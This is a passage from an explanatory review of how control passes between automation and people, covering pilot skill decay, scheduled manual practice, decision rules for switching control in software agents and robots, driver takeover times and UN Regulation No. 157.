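The differences in missed speeds and altitudes were not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of recent practice. Pilots had more trouble in the missed approach, the busy phase after they abandon a landing. When flying it by hand, they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds. Overall, Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' manual control to be rusty but mostly intact.

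Navigation was much worse. Modern airliners have a flight management computer that stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to the next leg automatically. None of the 16 pilots practised navigating by radio beacons without it. When the researchers took it away, 15 of them could still tune a beacon, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged where they should abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. The others tended to go wrong because they did not check the chart, work out their position and prepare the next step, all of which the computer normally does for them.

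The researchers also disabled the warnings for failed instruments and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when an altimeter was faulty, only 69% cross-checked it against the others in the cockpit, and 75% strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

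Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in those errors. Its correlation with repeated stall warnings was stronger, at 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their skills when they let their minds drift instead of following the automation closely.

This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, without earlier scores for comparison, so they could not observe anyone's skill declining. Pilots whose attention drifts easily may always have been weaker at navigation. The error rates also probably overstate the danger on a real flight, where the warnings would work and a second pilot would speak up. In the simulator, the copilot was told not to point out mistakes. The contrast between manual and mental skills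 is more convincing because it matches the 1971 results, which came from pilots who had not flown at all for months.

Casner and colleagues add that their reassuring findings on manual control depend on thorough early training. A pilot who never learned to fly well by hand has no such skill to retain, and Bainbridge had a similar fear about later generations of plant operators.

### Planned periods of manual control

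One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She knew of a plant where operators did so without permission, switching to manual at night unless a manager was present. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a manual period would make people better at watching the automation afterwards.

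Participants did the same three jobs as in the complacency experiment. The detailed figures come from an earlier account in Morrison's collection, which describes 18 people with no pilot training and three sessions of 30 minutes. For the first 40 minutes, automation monitored the engines and everyone had to catch the failures it missed. For the next ten minutes, one group had to monitor the engines without help. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many failures had to do this. A control group kept the automation throughout. After those ten minutes, everyone had the automation again.

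In the first 40 minutes, all three groups detected only about 35% of the automation's failures. Two of the groups could then receive a manual period, and after it they averaged about 62%. In the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, they detected about 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the control group. Giving the manual period to everyone in a group or only to those who were doing badly made little difference. Experienced pilots also improved, though they started from a higher level.

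The advantage shrank over the rest of the experiment. It is unclear exactly how long it lasted, because one account in the collection says participants worked for 40 minutes after the manual period and another says 70. In a follow-up, the researchers gave a group two manual periods separated by 20 minutes of automated running, and the group's detection rate stayed above its original level. They concluded that repeated manual periods could sustain the benefit and that a higher standard of monitoring would require more of these periods.

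These experiments are the most direct evidence that a planned return to manual control helps, but they don't show why. Doing the job manually may have refreshed people's understanding of the engines, reminded them that the engines mattered, or broken the monotony. A group that received a reminder or a short break instead of a turn at manual control would have helped to separate these explanations.

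It is also hard to know how far the result applies outside the laboratory. The researchers could measure detection in ten-minute blocks only because the automation failed often. A pilot or plant operator may go months without seeing a serious failure, and a couple of hours in a simulator can't show whether a manual period still helps days later. In real work, a manual period also means that the person temporarily does a job the automation may do better.

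Manual periods can also be too frequent. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, 24 people worked manually for ten minutes, with automation for ten, and then manually for ten more. They did no worse when they returned to manual control, and on average did slightly better. But in a study where control of the tracking task switched between the person and the automation 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes, preliminary results showed worse performance with more switches. The helpful interval between manual periods is probably longer than such frequent switching allows, but shorter than the long automated stretches in which people stop noticing failures. It may also differ from task to task.

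Under US rules described by Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. The second limit is shorter because mental skills have been found to fade faster. Neither limit does much to maintain the skills of an airline pilot who flies every week with the automation on, so many airlines let their pilots switch off some of it now and then to stay in practice.

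How much automation to switch off depends on which skill needs practice. Casner and colleagues conclude that flying by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, and they recommend at least some practice without it. But turning off the flight director doesn't exercise the skills that had faded most in their study, because a pilot who steers by hand along a route the computer is tracking gets no practice in working out where the aircraft is or what comes next. For these skills, the researchers suggest practice in flight or in regular retraining, and note that inexpensive computer-based simulators may be good enough. They also suggest training pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

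Practising for rare failures is harder. Pilots who said their airline's retraining covered puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than the others, perhaps because the training used a few familiar examples. Bainbridge had already pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She recommended practising general strategies for solving problems. She thought it inadequate to train operators only to follow written procedures, since their job is to deal with whatever the procedures leave out. She concluded that the plants where operators have to step in least often may have to spend the most on training them.

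## Rules for deciding when to switch

Airlines and plants can schedule periods of manual control, but most switches between machine and person can't be scheduled. The person or the software has to decide when to switch while the system is running. The rules for this decision differ in who may start a switch, what evidence triggers it and whether they account for the disruption the switch itself causes.

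### Who starts the switch

With adaptable automation, the person decides when to switch, as a driver does when she turns cruise control on or off. Adaptive automation switches automatically, as in the engine-monitoring group where only people who were missing too many failures got a manual period. An AI agent that switches to manual approval on its own would be another example. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can take control from the other.

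An operator who decides when to switch can use knowledge the machine lacks. For example, a robot's operator may see interference building up in the sensors and take over before the automation gets into difficulty. But she has to notice the need, which is hard if she has stopped watching and impossible if the radio link fails. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, report that operators also switch out of preference, tending to return to the mode they like best. People who switched often with one version of the controls also did so with another, but they did no better at the task than those who switched less.

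Automatic switching doesn't depend on the operator noticing anything. However, it can interrupt her during a manoeuvre, and she may not realize that control has changed.

### What triggers a switch

Designers can list in advance the events that should trigger a switch. A delivery robot might call its operator whenever it reaches a closed door. Such a rule is easy to check, but it doesn't cover events missing from the list, and Schmidt and Herrmann expected unforeseen needs to cause most interventions. It also triggers a switch when the event is harmless, for instance when somebody is already opening the door.

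A rule based on measured performance covers problems that nobody listed in advance. The software compares the machine's progress with the expected progress and switches when the shortfall is too large. The switch therefore comes after something has already gone wrong, and the same shortfall can have opposite causes. Chiou and colleagues describe a robot that stands still because its operator is busy elsewhere, and another that makes no progress because its operator is reversing it out of a corner. Switching to automatic driving helps in the first case but may cause a collision in the second.

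The operator's state could also trigger a switch. Chiou and colleagues cite one proposal to switch when the operator seems bored, stressed or drowsy, and a purely theoretical one to count how often the operator gives commands and how many of them are dangerous. Such signs are ambiguous, since an operator who gives few commands may be overloaded or simply satisfied. Even a perfect reading of drowsiness would not establish that the machine could do the job better. Measuring emotions directly also takes preparation. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of how automated interventions affect people controlling two robot arms, calibrates its sensors to each participant and has people label their own emotional state after each trial.

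A machine can also hand over control when it is uncertain what to do. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a 1999 approach that made uncertainty the only criterion. This fails if the person has no better information than the machine, if the person can't answer in time, or if the machine has high confidence in a wrong decision. Software that Scerri and colleagues built to manage their own group's meetings cancelled one with their division's director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.

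*Flip Co-op* (2025) mentions two other triggers, communication delays and the operator's level of trust, and Scerri and colleagues mention the harm a wrong automatic decision could do. Most of these describe only the machine or only the person, while a sensible switch depends on comparing the two.

### A threshold with a gap

A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Let p be the chance that the automation errs on the next decision and q the chance that the person does. Let C be the loss from an error and K the loss from switching, including the time and attention she needs to understand the situation.

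If the automation is in control, leaving it there has an expected cost of pC. Handing over costs qC + K. If the person is in control, leaving her there costs qC, and handing back costs pC + K. Comparing the costs in each case and dividing by C gives two thresholds:

- Hand over to the person when p > q + K/C.
- Hand back to the automation when p < q − K/C.

Suppose an error costs C = 1,000, a switch costs K = 5, and an alert person errs 2% of the time. K/C is then 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, so the automation should hand the task to the person when its own chance of error rises above 2.5% and take it back when that chance falls below 1.5%. Between those values, whichever of the two has control should keep it.

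The gap prevents rapid switching. With a single threshold at 0.02, an estimate that alternated between 0.019 and 0.021 would switch control at every reading. Each switch would cost 5 and reduce the expected cost of errors by only 1. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

People who have been out of the loop err more, so q depends on what the person has been doing. If a disengaged person errs 10% of the time, both thresholds move:

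| State of the person | q | Hand over above | Hand back below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Disengaged | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.095 |

At p = 0.06, handing over to the alert person cuts the expected cost from 60 to 25, while handing over to the disengaged person raises it to 105. A trigger that measured only the machine's uncertainty would treat the two cases alike. When the person is disengaged, a designer might do better to slow the machine down, or to warn the person early enough to lower q before she has to act, because the automation is still three times as likely to err as an alert person.

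The rule covers only the next decision, which matters when the person will keep control for longer. Spreading the loss from switching over ten decisions lowers the alert person's handover threshold from 0.025 to 0.0205. A disengaged person may also recover. If her chance of error were 0.10 on the first decision and 0.02 on the next nine, the expected loss over all ten would be 285, including the switch, compared with 600 if the automation stayed in charge at p = 0.06. The one-step rule would have left the automation in charge. This calculation assumes that all ten decisions matter equally, but in an emergency the first may matter most.

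Nobody knows p or q to three decimal places, and a gap of 0.01 prevents repeated switching back and forth only if the estimate of p varies by less than that. A system with noisy estimates therefore needs a wider gap than the losses from switching alone would justify.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had already applied this kind of reasoning to office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the chance that she would want to schedule something. The developers had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages. LookOut could then open her calendar and try to fill in an appointment, ask her whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

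Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't act, when the user wants help or doesn't. The program should act if acting has the higher average value, weighted by the probability that the user wants help. Under his equations, it should act when that probability is above W/(W + M), where W is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want help and M is the loss from not acting when the user does.

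Asking is usually better than acting when she doesn't want help, and worse when she does, because it costs her an extra step. The values in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Option | She wants help | She doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the program cannot ask the user whether she wants help, it should act when the probability that she does is above 0.57. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. The thresholds depend on the situation. If she is concentrating on something else, so that an unwanted calendar window would be worth 0 instead of 0.2, the threshold for acting rises to 0.80.

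The simple rule above makes the same comparison more crudely. It treats every error as equally serious, while Horvitz's method can treat an unwanted appointment as less serious than a missed one. The simple rule also has no option to ask the person, which would leave them one decision and the machine the rest of the work. But LookOut judged each message separately, so Horvitz did not need a gap to stop control from switching back and forth.

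Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. Users could set the two thresholds. He describes how the program worked but gives no measurements of how often its choices suited people.

If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, had its animated character make an apologetic gesture, and disappeared. Dropping a question this way does little harm when the question is only an offer to open a calendar.

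### When the person does not answer

Doing nothing is a worse fallback when other people are waiting. Scerri and colleagues learned this from Electric Elves, which gave members of their research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. Friday's tasks included predicting whether its user would be on time for a meeting and, if not, delaying the meeting or telling the others to start without her.

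The first version of Friday learned from the user's earlier answers when to decide alone and when to ask. If the user didn't reply, Friday kept waiting while her colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. Once, the limit ran out and Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another user's Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

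Scerri and colleagues concluded that transferring control once, with a fixed fallback, was too rigid. They replaced it with a planned sequence of steps called a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the software agent, and D changes the arrangements to allow more time for the decision. H(5)A means that Friday asks the user, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides if she hasn't given one. With HDA, Friday asks, delays the meeting if she hasn't answered, and decides only if she still doesn't answer.

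The best strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person will probably answer, what waiting costs, and what a delay costs and gains. Users answered in five minutes on average at their desks but took an hour on a handheld computer. Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected value of several strategies for a small meeting in which the user plays an active part:

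| Where the user is | Decide at once (A) | Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) | Ask, delay, then decide (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | about −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | about −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the other strategies is more informative. Asking her first helps a lot in all three places, but a delay adds almost nothing when she is in her office and makes things worse when she is away. For a large meeting where she would only listen, asking her while she was away was no better than deciding at once.

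They also worked out that the agent should take a decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the amount by which the person's decision would be better. This does not always happen. If the cost of waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, an agent that was right to ask is also right to keep waiting. Delays are most useful when an answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely, because extra time makes no difference if the person will answer soon anyway or won't answer at all.

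The final version of Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and value of what follows. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 situations. When the researchers varied the penalties in the model, Friday asked its user most often when the penalty for delaying a meeting was moderate. With a small penalty, Friday could decide alone because a mistake did little harm, and with a very large one, it was clear that the meeting should not be delayed. Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, because at some point waiting for the user's reply became too harmful. Higher stakes can therefore lead to less human control, at least when the human may be slow to reply.

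Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the change of method, Friday did not repeat its earlier serious mistakes, though it sometimes prompted users a few minutes too soon. Users could forbid certain actions, and some banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late. These results from real use are encouraging, but the users belonged to the group that built the system, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side.

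### Learning when to switch

Scerri and colleagues had to estimate how well people decide and how fast they answer. An algorithm can learn some of this by switching control in different ways and recording the results. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that adds up three penalties at each step: one for the consequences of the action, one for using the person's time and one for each switch. Among plans that are otherwise equally good, it therefore chooses the one with the fewest switches.

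Before each trip, the algorithm uses its records to estimate a plausible range for how each driver behaves and how the road ahead changes. It then picks the switching plan that would have the lowest cost if the most favourable estimates in that range were true. As a result, it tries drivers in situations where it has little data, and the results narrow the range and improve the plan. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues proved that the average extra cost per step, compared with the best possible switching plan, shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

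They tested the algorithm in a simple simulation of a three-lane road. Each trip lasted ten steps, and at every step the car moved forward and could change lanes. The penalty was 2 for driving onto grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. They had trained the machine driver on empty roads, where it was nearly perfect. The simulated human misjudged the penalty for each lane by a random amount but handled heavy traffic better than the machine. The algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and switch to the human as traffic increased. When there was no penalty for human control or for switching, it gave the human control more often.

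With one human and one machine over 20,000 trips, the switching method did about as well as a standard learning algorithm. It clearly outperformed that algorithm with ten teams on similar roads, because it learns about the road separately from the drivers and can pool data from all ten teams.

The drivers were all simulated and drove equally well however long they had been idle, so q in the simple rule never changed. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that real people often change when control switches. An algorithm that learned q while its driver was alert would call on her too readily after an hour of inactivity. It also has to make poor switches in order to learn, which is harmless in a simulation but might cause crashes on a road. A related paper, *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021), also trains the machine's own behaviour on the assumption that a person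 will make some of the decisions.

### Two robots and a fight over control

Chiou and colleagues tested automatic switching with real operators. The operators could drive a wheeled robot with a joypad, or click on a destination and let the robot find its way there. The switcher measured how far the robot's speed towards its goal fell below an ideal speed. A route planner supplied the ideal speed, using an idealized map without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles.

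The robot's speed varies from moment to moment, so the switcher smoothed the shortfall. Each new reading made up 6% of the smoothed value, and the previous smoothed value made up the other 94%. The first version switched whenever the smoothed value passed 0.07 metres per second. Starting from zero, the value would pass that threshold after 20 consecutive readings at the maximum shortfall of 0.1. The researchers had chosen these numbers by replaying earlier sessions and finding the values that best matched when operators had switched on their own.

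In a pilot test, this version still switched far too often. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, which sorts readings into overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large". They also added a rule against switching while the robot was reversing. The system announced each automatic switch with an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice.

In the first experiment, 16 people steered a simulated robot through a maze and back. Artificial sensor noise disrupted the automatic driving in one part of the maze, and in another the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through a university building to look for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. They had to mark their finds on a floor plan. Workload is measured on a 100-point scale.

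| Experiment | Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot | Switcher only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated robot | Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot | Nobody (manual driving) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | – |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

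In the simulation, people finished sooner and reported less work with automatic switching, and one said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful". Chiou and colleagues accept that learning may explain part of the gain, because the figures for operator-only switching came from the same people seven months earlier, and they had practised the maze and the picture task since then. When both the operator and the switcher could switch, the switcher made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four of the 16 people it made none. So few switches probably don't account for the whole improvement of 44 seconds. The result for the switcher alone is better evidence that its timing was reasonable, since those operators could not choose when to switch, although they too had practised driving the robot.

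The second experiment removed this problem by testing all three arrangements in the same period and varying their order. Operators who could switch themselves were significantly faster than those driving manually. Adding the automatic switcher gave no measurable benefit over either arrangement, and operators switched back and forth much more often.

Problems arose when operators did something the route planner did not expect, such as driving closer to a hazard sign to read it or struggling to get past a box in a doorway. The switcher registered slow progress and gave control to the automatic driving, and the operators took it back to finish what they were doing. Consistent with this account, operators made about 11.7 switches per run in addition to the switcher's 3.4, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch. Runs with more automatic switches also took longer, though this might be because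 slower operators triggered the switcher more often.

The software blocked further automatic switches for a couple of seconds after each switch, but this did not prevent the conflict. A gap between two thresholds would probably not have prevented it either, because both remedies deal with noisy measurements. Here the measurement was accurate but referred to the wrong goal, because the software's destination was still the centre of the room when the operator wanted to be next to the sign. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting what the operator intends, explaining each switch, and letting either side refuse one. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a module of this last kind, in which robot and operator settle the level of autonomy through an interface.

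### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons do not show a consistent advantage for shared control, though it might avoid such fights because neither side has to give up control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control with switching in steering a simulated telepresence robot, which lets a person look around a distant place. In the switching version, users pressed a button to take over from the automatic driving, and in the shared version, their joystick movements adjusted the robot's path while it drove. The outcomes were similar.

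*SAPS* (2026) tested people working with a robot that ran a pretrained AI model. The robot alone succeeded in only 8.3% of trials, and people with full manual control succeeded in 44.0% in simulation and 34.5% on hardware. When people could take over temporarily, success rose to 65.5% in simulation and 77.4% on hardware. Blending the person's commands with the model's gave 44.0% and 64.3%, and another method of combining them gave 75.0% and 67.2%. Temporary takeover therefore did best on hardware but not in simulation. Each test had only 13 or 14 people, so the ranking is uncertain, but temporary takeover beat both full manual control and full automation by a wide margin. On hardware, people who used takeovers were in control 44% of the time.

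How long a person keeps control also affects how often they have to take it. *AURA* (2026), on a system for navigating city streets, replayed 29 scenarios, assuming that each takeover lasted one, two or three seconds instead of an instant. Longer takeovers covered moments that would otherwise have triggered new ones, so the number of switches fell, but the share of time under human control rose. A designer who wants fewer interruptions may have to ask for more of the person's time.

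Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, account for the possibility that the person may not step in when she should, which the simple rule leaves out. If she steps in with probability r, and the cost K arises whether or not she does, the handover threshold becomes q + K/(rC). For the alert person in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.03 if r is 0.5, and to 0.07 if r is 0.1. Their rule has the same form, but its costs vary with the state of the machine. If r is too low, it is never best to count on the person to step in unprompted, and the machine should request the handover as well.

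They tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set altitude in three seconds. The simulated human controller moved the drone quickly at high cost, and the automatic controller moved it slowly at low cost.

| Rule | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always automatic | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
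| Best rule, allowing for r and switching costs | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The plain performance trigger did worse than never switching. Bad timing may explain this better than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan blame, since the trigger switched only about half as often as the best rule. Their model penalizes a switch more the further the drone is from its target, so a rule that waits for a large error switches when the penalty is largest.

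The best rule outperformed constant human control by only 6%, even though it knew in advance how likely the simulated person was to step in at each moment. For real operators, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating r from how often the person has overridden the machine. That record could mislead, since an operator who leaves a machine alone because it is reliable would have the same low score as one who has stopped paying attention.

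## Handing control to a driver in a moving car

A switching rule can determine when a person should take over, but she still needs time to do it. While she gets ready, a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway covers 36 metres every second. The evidence on how control passes from automation to a person is unusually detailed for cars, because researchers have timed the change in thousands of drivers and regulators have set time limits for it.

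### Who has to watch the road

Carmakers and regulators describe driving automation with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from level 0, where the person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At levels 2, 3 and 4, the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches, but the person has different duties:

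| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the automation reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver must notice and step in at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The automation | The car issues a takeover request, and the driver must respond in time |
| 4 | The automation | The car brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over |

The automation level describes the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at level 2 once the traffic speeds up.

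A driver at level 2 may give as few commands in an hour as a driver at level 3, so the granularity of control can be the same. But the level 2 driver has to keep checking the road, which people do badly for long periods. At level 3, often called eyes-off driving, the driver may read or watch a film as long as she can take over when the car alerts her.

### One takeover, second by second

Suppose a driver is reading on a hand-held phone at 130 km/h when her car sounds a takeover request because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes what she has to do before she can steer or brake. She has to notice the signal, work out what it means and choose a response. She also has to put down the phone and move her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals.

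After a takeover request, researchers time when the driver's gaze starts to move, when her eyes reach the road, when her hands reach the wheel, and when she first steers or brakes. The takeover time is the interval from the request to that first steering or braking input. In many studies, a takeover counts as soon as the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way.

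According to a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, a driver in this position would reach that point after 2.7 seconds on average. The car would have travelled 98 metres by then. In a separate experiment, Zhang and others found that moving the arms from another activity to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request, so a better alarm can shorten only part of the delay.

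A driver who has started steering again may not yet be driving well. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering. Their gaze also stayed erratic for a while when the switch-off followed a period of looking away, but it was steadier when the switch-off came at regular intervals and they could predict it.

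At 130 km/h, a car travels 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in 35 to 40 seconds. A study that measured only the time to the first input would count this driver as back in control more than half a minute before her steering had settled. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, list other observed after-effects. After travelling in an automated convoy, drivers followed the car in front more closely. Even drivers with enough time to take over could respond late or wrongly because they had not understood the situation.

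### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The studies produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

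The researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and built a model that combined both kinds of evidence. The table shows the model's estimates. The baseline is a driver at level 3 or above who is looking at something other than the road, has her hands free and hears an urgent request, with no other traffic to consider. Each other row changes one condition.

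| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 automation | 1.62 s |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound with the request | 2.66 s |
| A device in the driver's hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Urgency has the largest effect on how quickly drivers take over. In experiments that varied the time available, drivers with more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average. An earlier review reported means of 2.05 seconds when drivers had four seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven.

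Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Drivers may respond quickly because they are in danger, and some studies found that those with little time did so but braked or swerved hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, and need not aim for the shortest takeover time.

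Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the published times come from drivers who had just practiced, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months between requests. Participants who could predict a request from the weather or a regular schedule were about half a second faster, though only a few studies tested this.

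Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but choose to take over sooner. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task, but this figure also comes from only a few studies.

### Why the average is a poor safety limit

A car that allowed only the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds would be unsafe, because a large share of drivers take longer. Adding a few seconds does not solve the problem unless the designer knows how much drivers' takeover times vary.

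How often drivers exceed a time limit for taking over depends on how much their times vary, as well as on the average. In a hypothetical example, two groups of drivers both take three seconds on average to take over, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.75 seconds in one group and 1.5 seconds in the other. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2 in 10,000 drivers in the first group need more than seven seconds, compared with about 210 in 10,000 in the second.

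Studies have found spreads of this size. When drivers had to brake for a bright red stop sign, their mean time was 0.87 seconds and the standard deviation was 28% of the mean. In the study with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 47% of the mean. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean times generally had larger spreads, with a correlation of 0.82. The mean therefore gives some indication of how slow the slower drivers are, but neither the mean nor a typical study of about 20 people can show how often a driver takes 20 seconds because she has fallen asleep.

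The published means also leave out some of the worst cases, because a participant who never responded had no takeover time to average. Testing in a simulator may instead lengthen the average, since people who know they can't be hurt may feel less need to hurry.

Earlier reviews suggested that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over and that ten seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any safe limit from their own data. Some drivers will miss any limit a regulator sets, so the car also needs a safe fallback.

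### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what must happen if the driver doesn't respond:

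1. The car gives a visual warning together with a sound, a vibration or another signal she can feel. It also shuts off any entertainment or work on its own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and must include something she can feel, unless the car is standing still.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
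4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The driver can't use it again until she has restarted the car.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. Cars that can change lanes by themselves may move to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder, while others stop in their own lane. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the manoeuvre reduces the risk when a driver doesn't take over but doesn't remove it.

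The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if she unfastens her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second. It must also monitor signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must demand a takeover. If these checks took as long as allowed and the car began its manoeuvre ten seconds after the demand, the automation would have kept driving normally for up to 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep, covering about two kilometres at 130 km/h.

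Other provisions deal with mode confusion. Schmidt and Herrmann asked what a car should do when someone presses a pedal and lets go. Under the regulation, pressing the brake or accelerator firmly triggers a transition demand, but it switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough to switch the system off, provided the car can confirm that the driver is paying attention, for instance because she is looking at the road. This test is stricter than the 2 degrees of steering used in many experiments.

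Once the system is off, the car must tell the driver so. It also must not switch by itself to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because she could think the automation was still driving. The regulation allows, but does not require, some corrective steering that fades out as she gets used to the wheel. This could help with the unsteady period that Merat's study found.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

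At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If the driver has not responded by then and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres to stop. The whole sequence takes 19 seconds and covers 524 metres. The table gives the same calculation for three speeds, rounded to the nearest five metres. It also shows how far ahead the regulation requires the car's sensors to reliably recognize an object.

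| Speed | Travelled in 10 s | Braking distance | Total | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 165 m | 35 m | 200 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 280 m | 95 m | 375 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 165 m | 525 m | 150 m |

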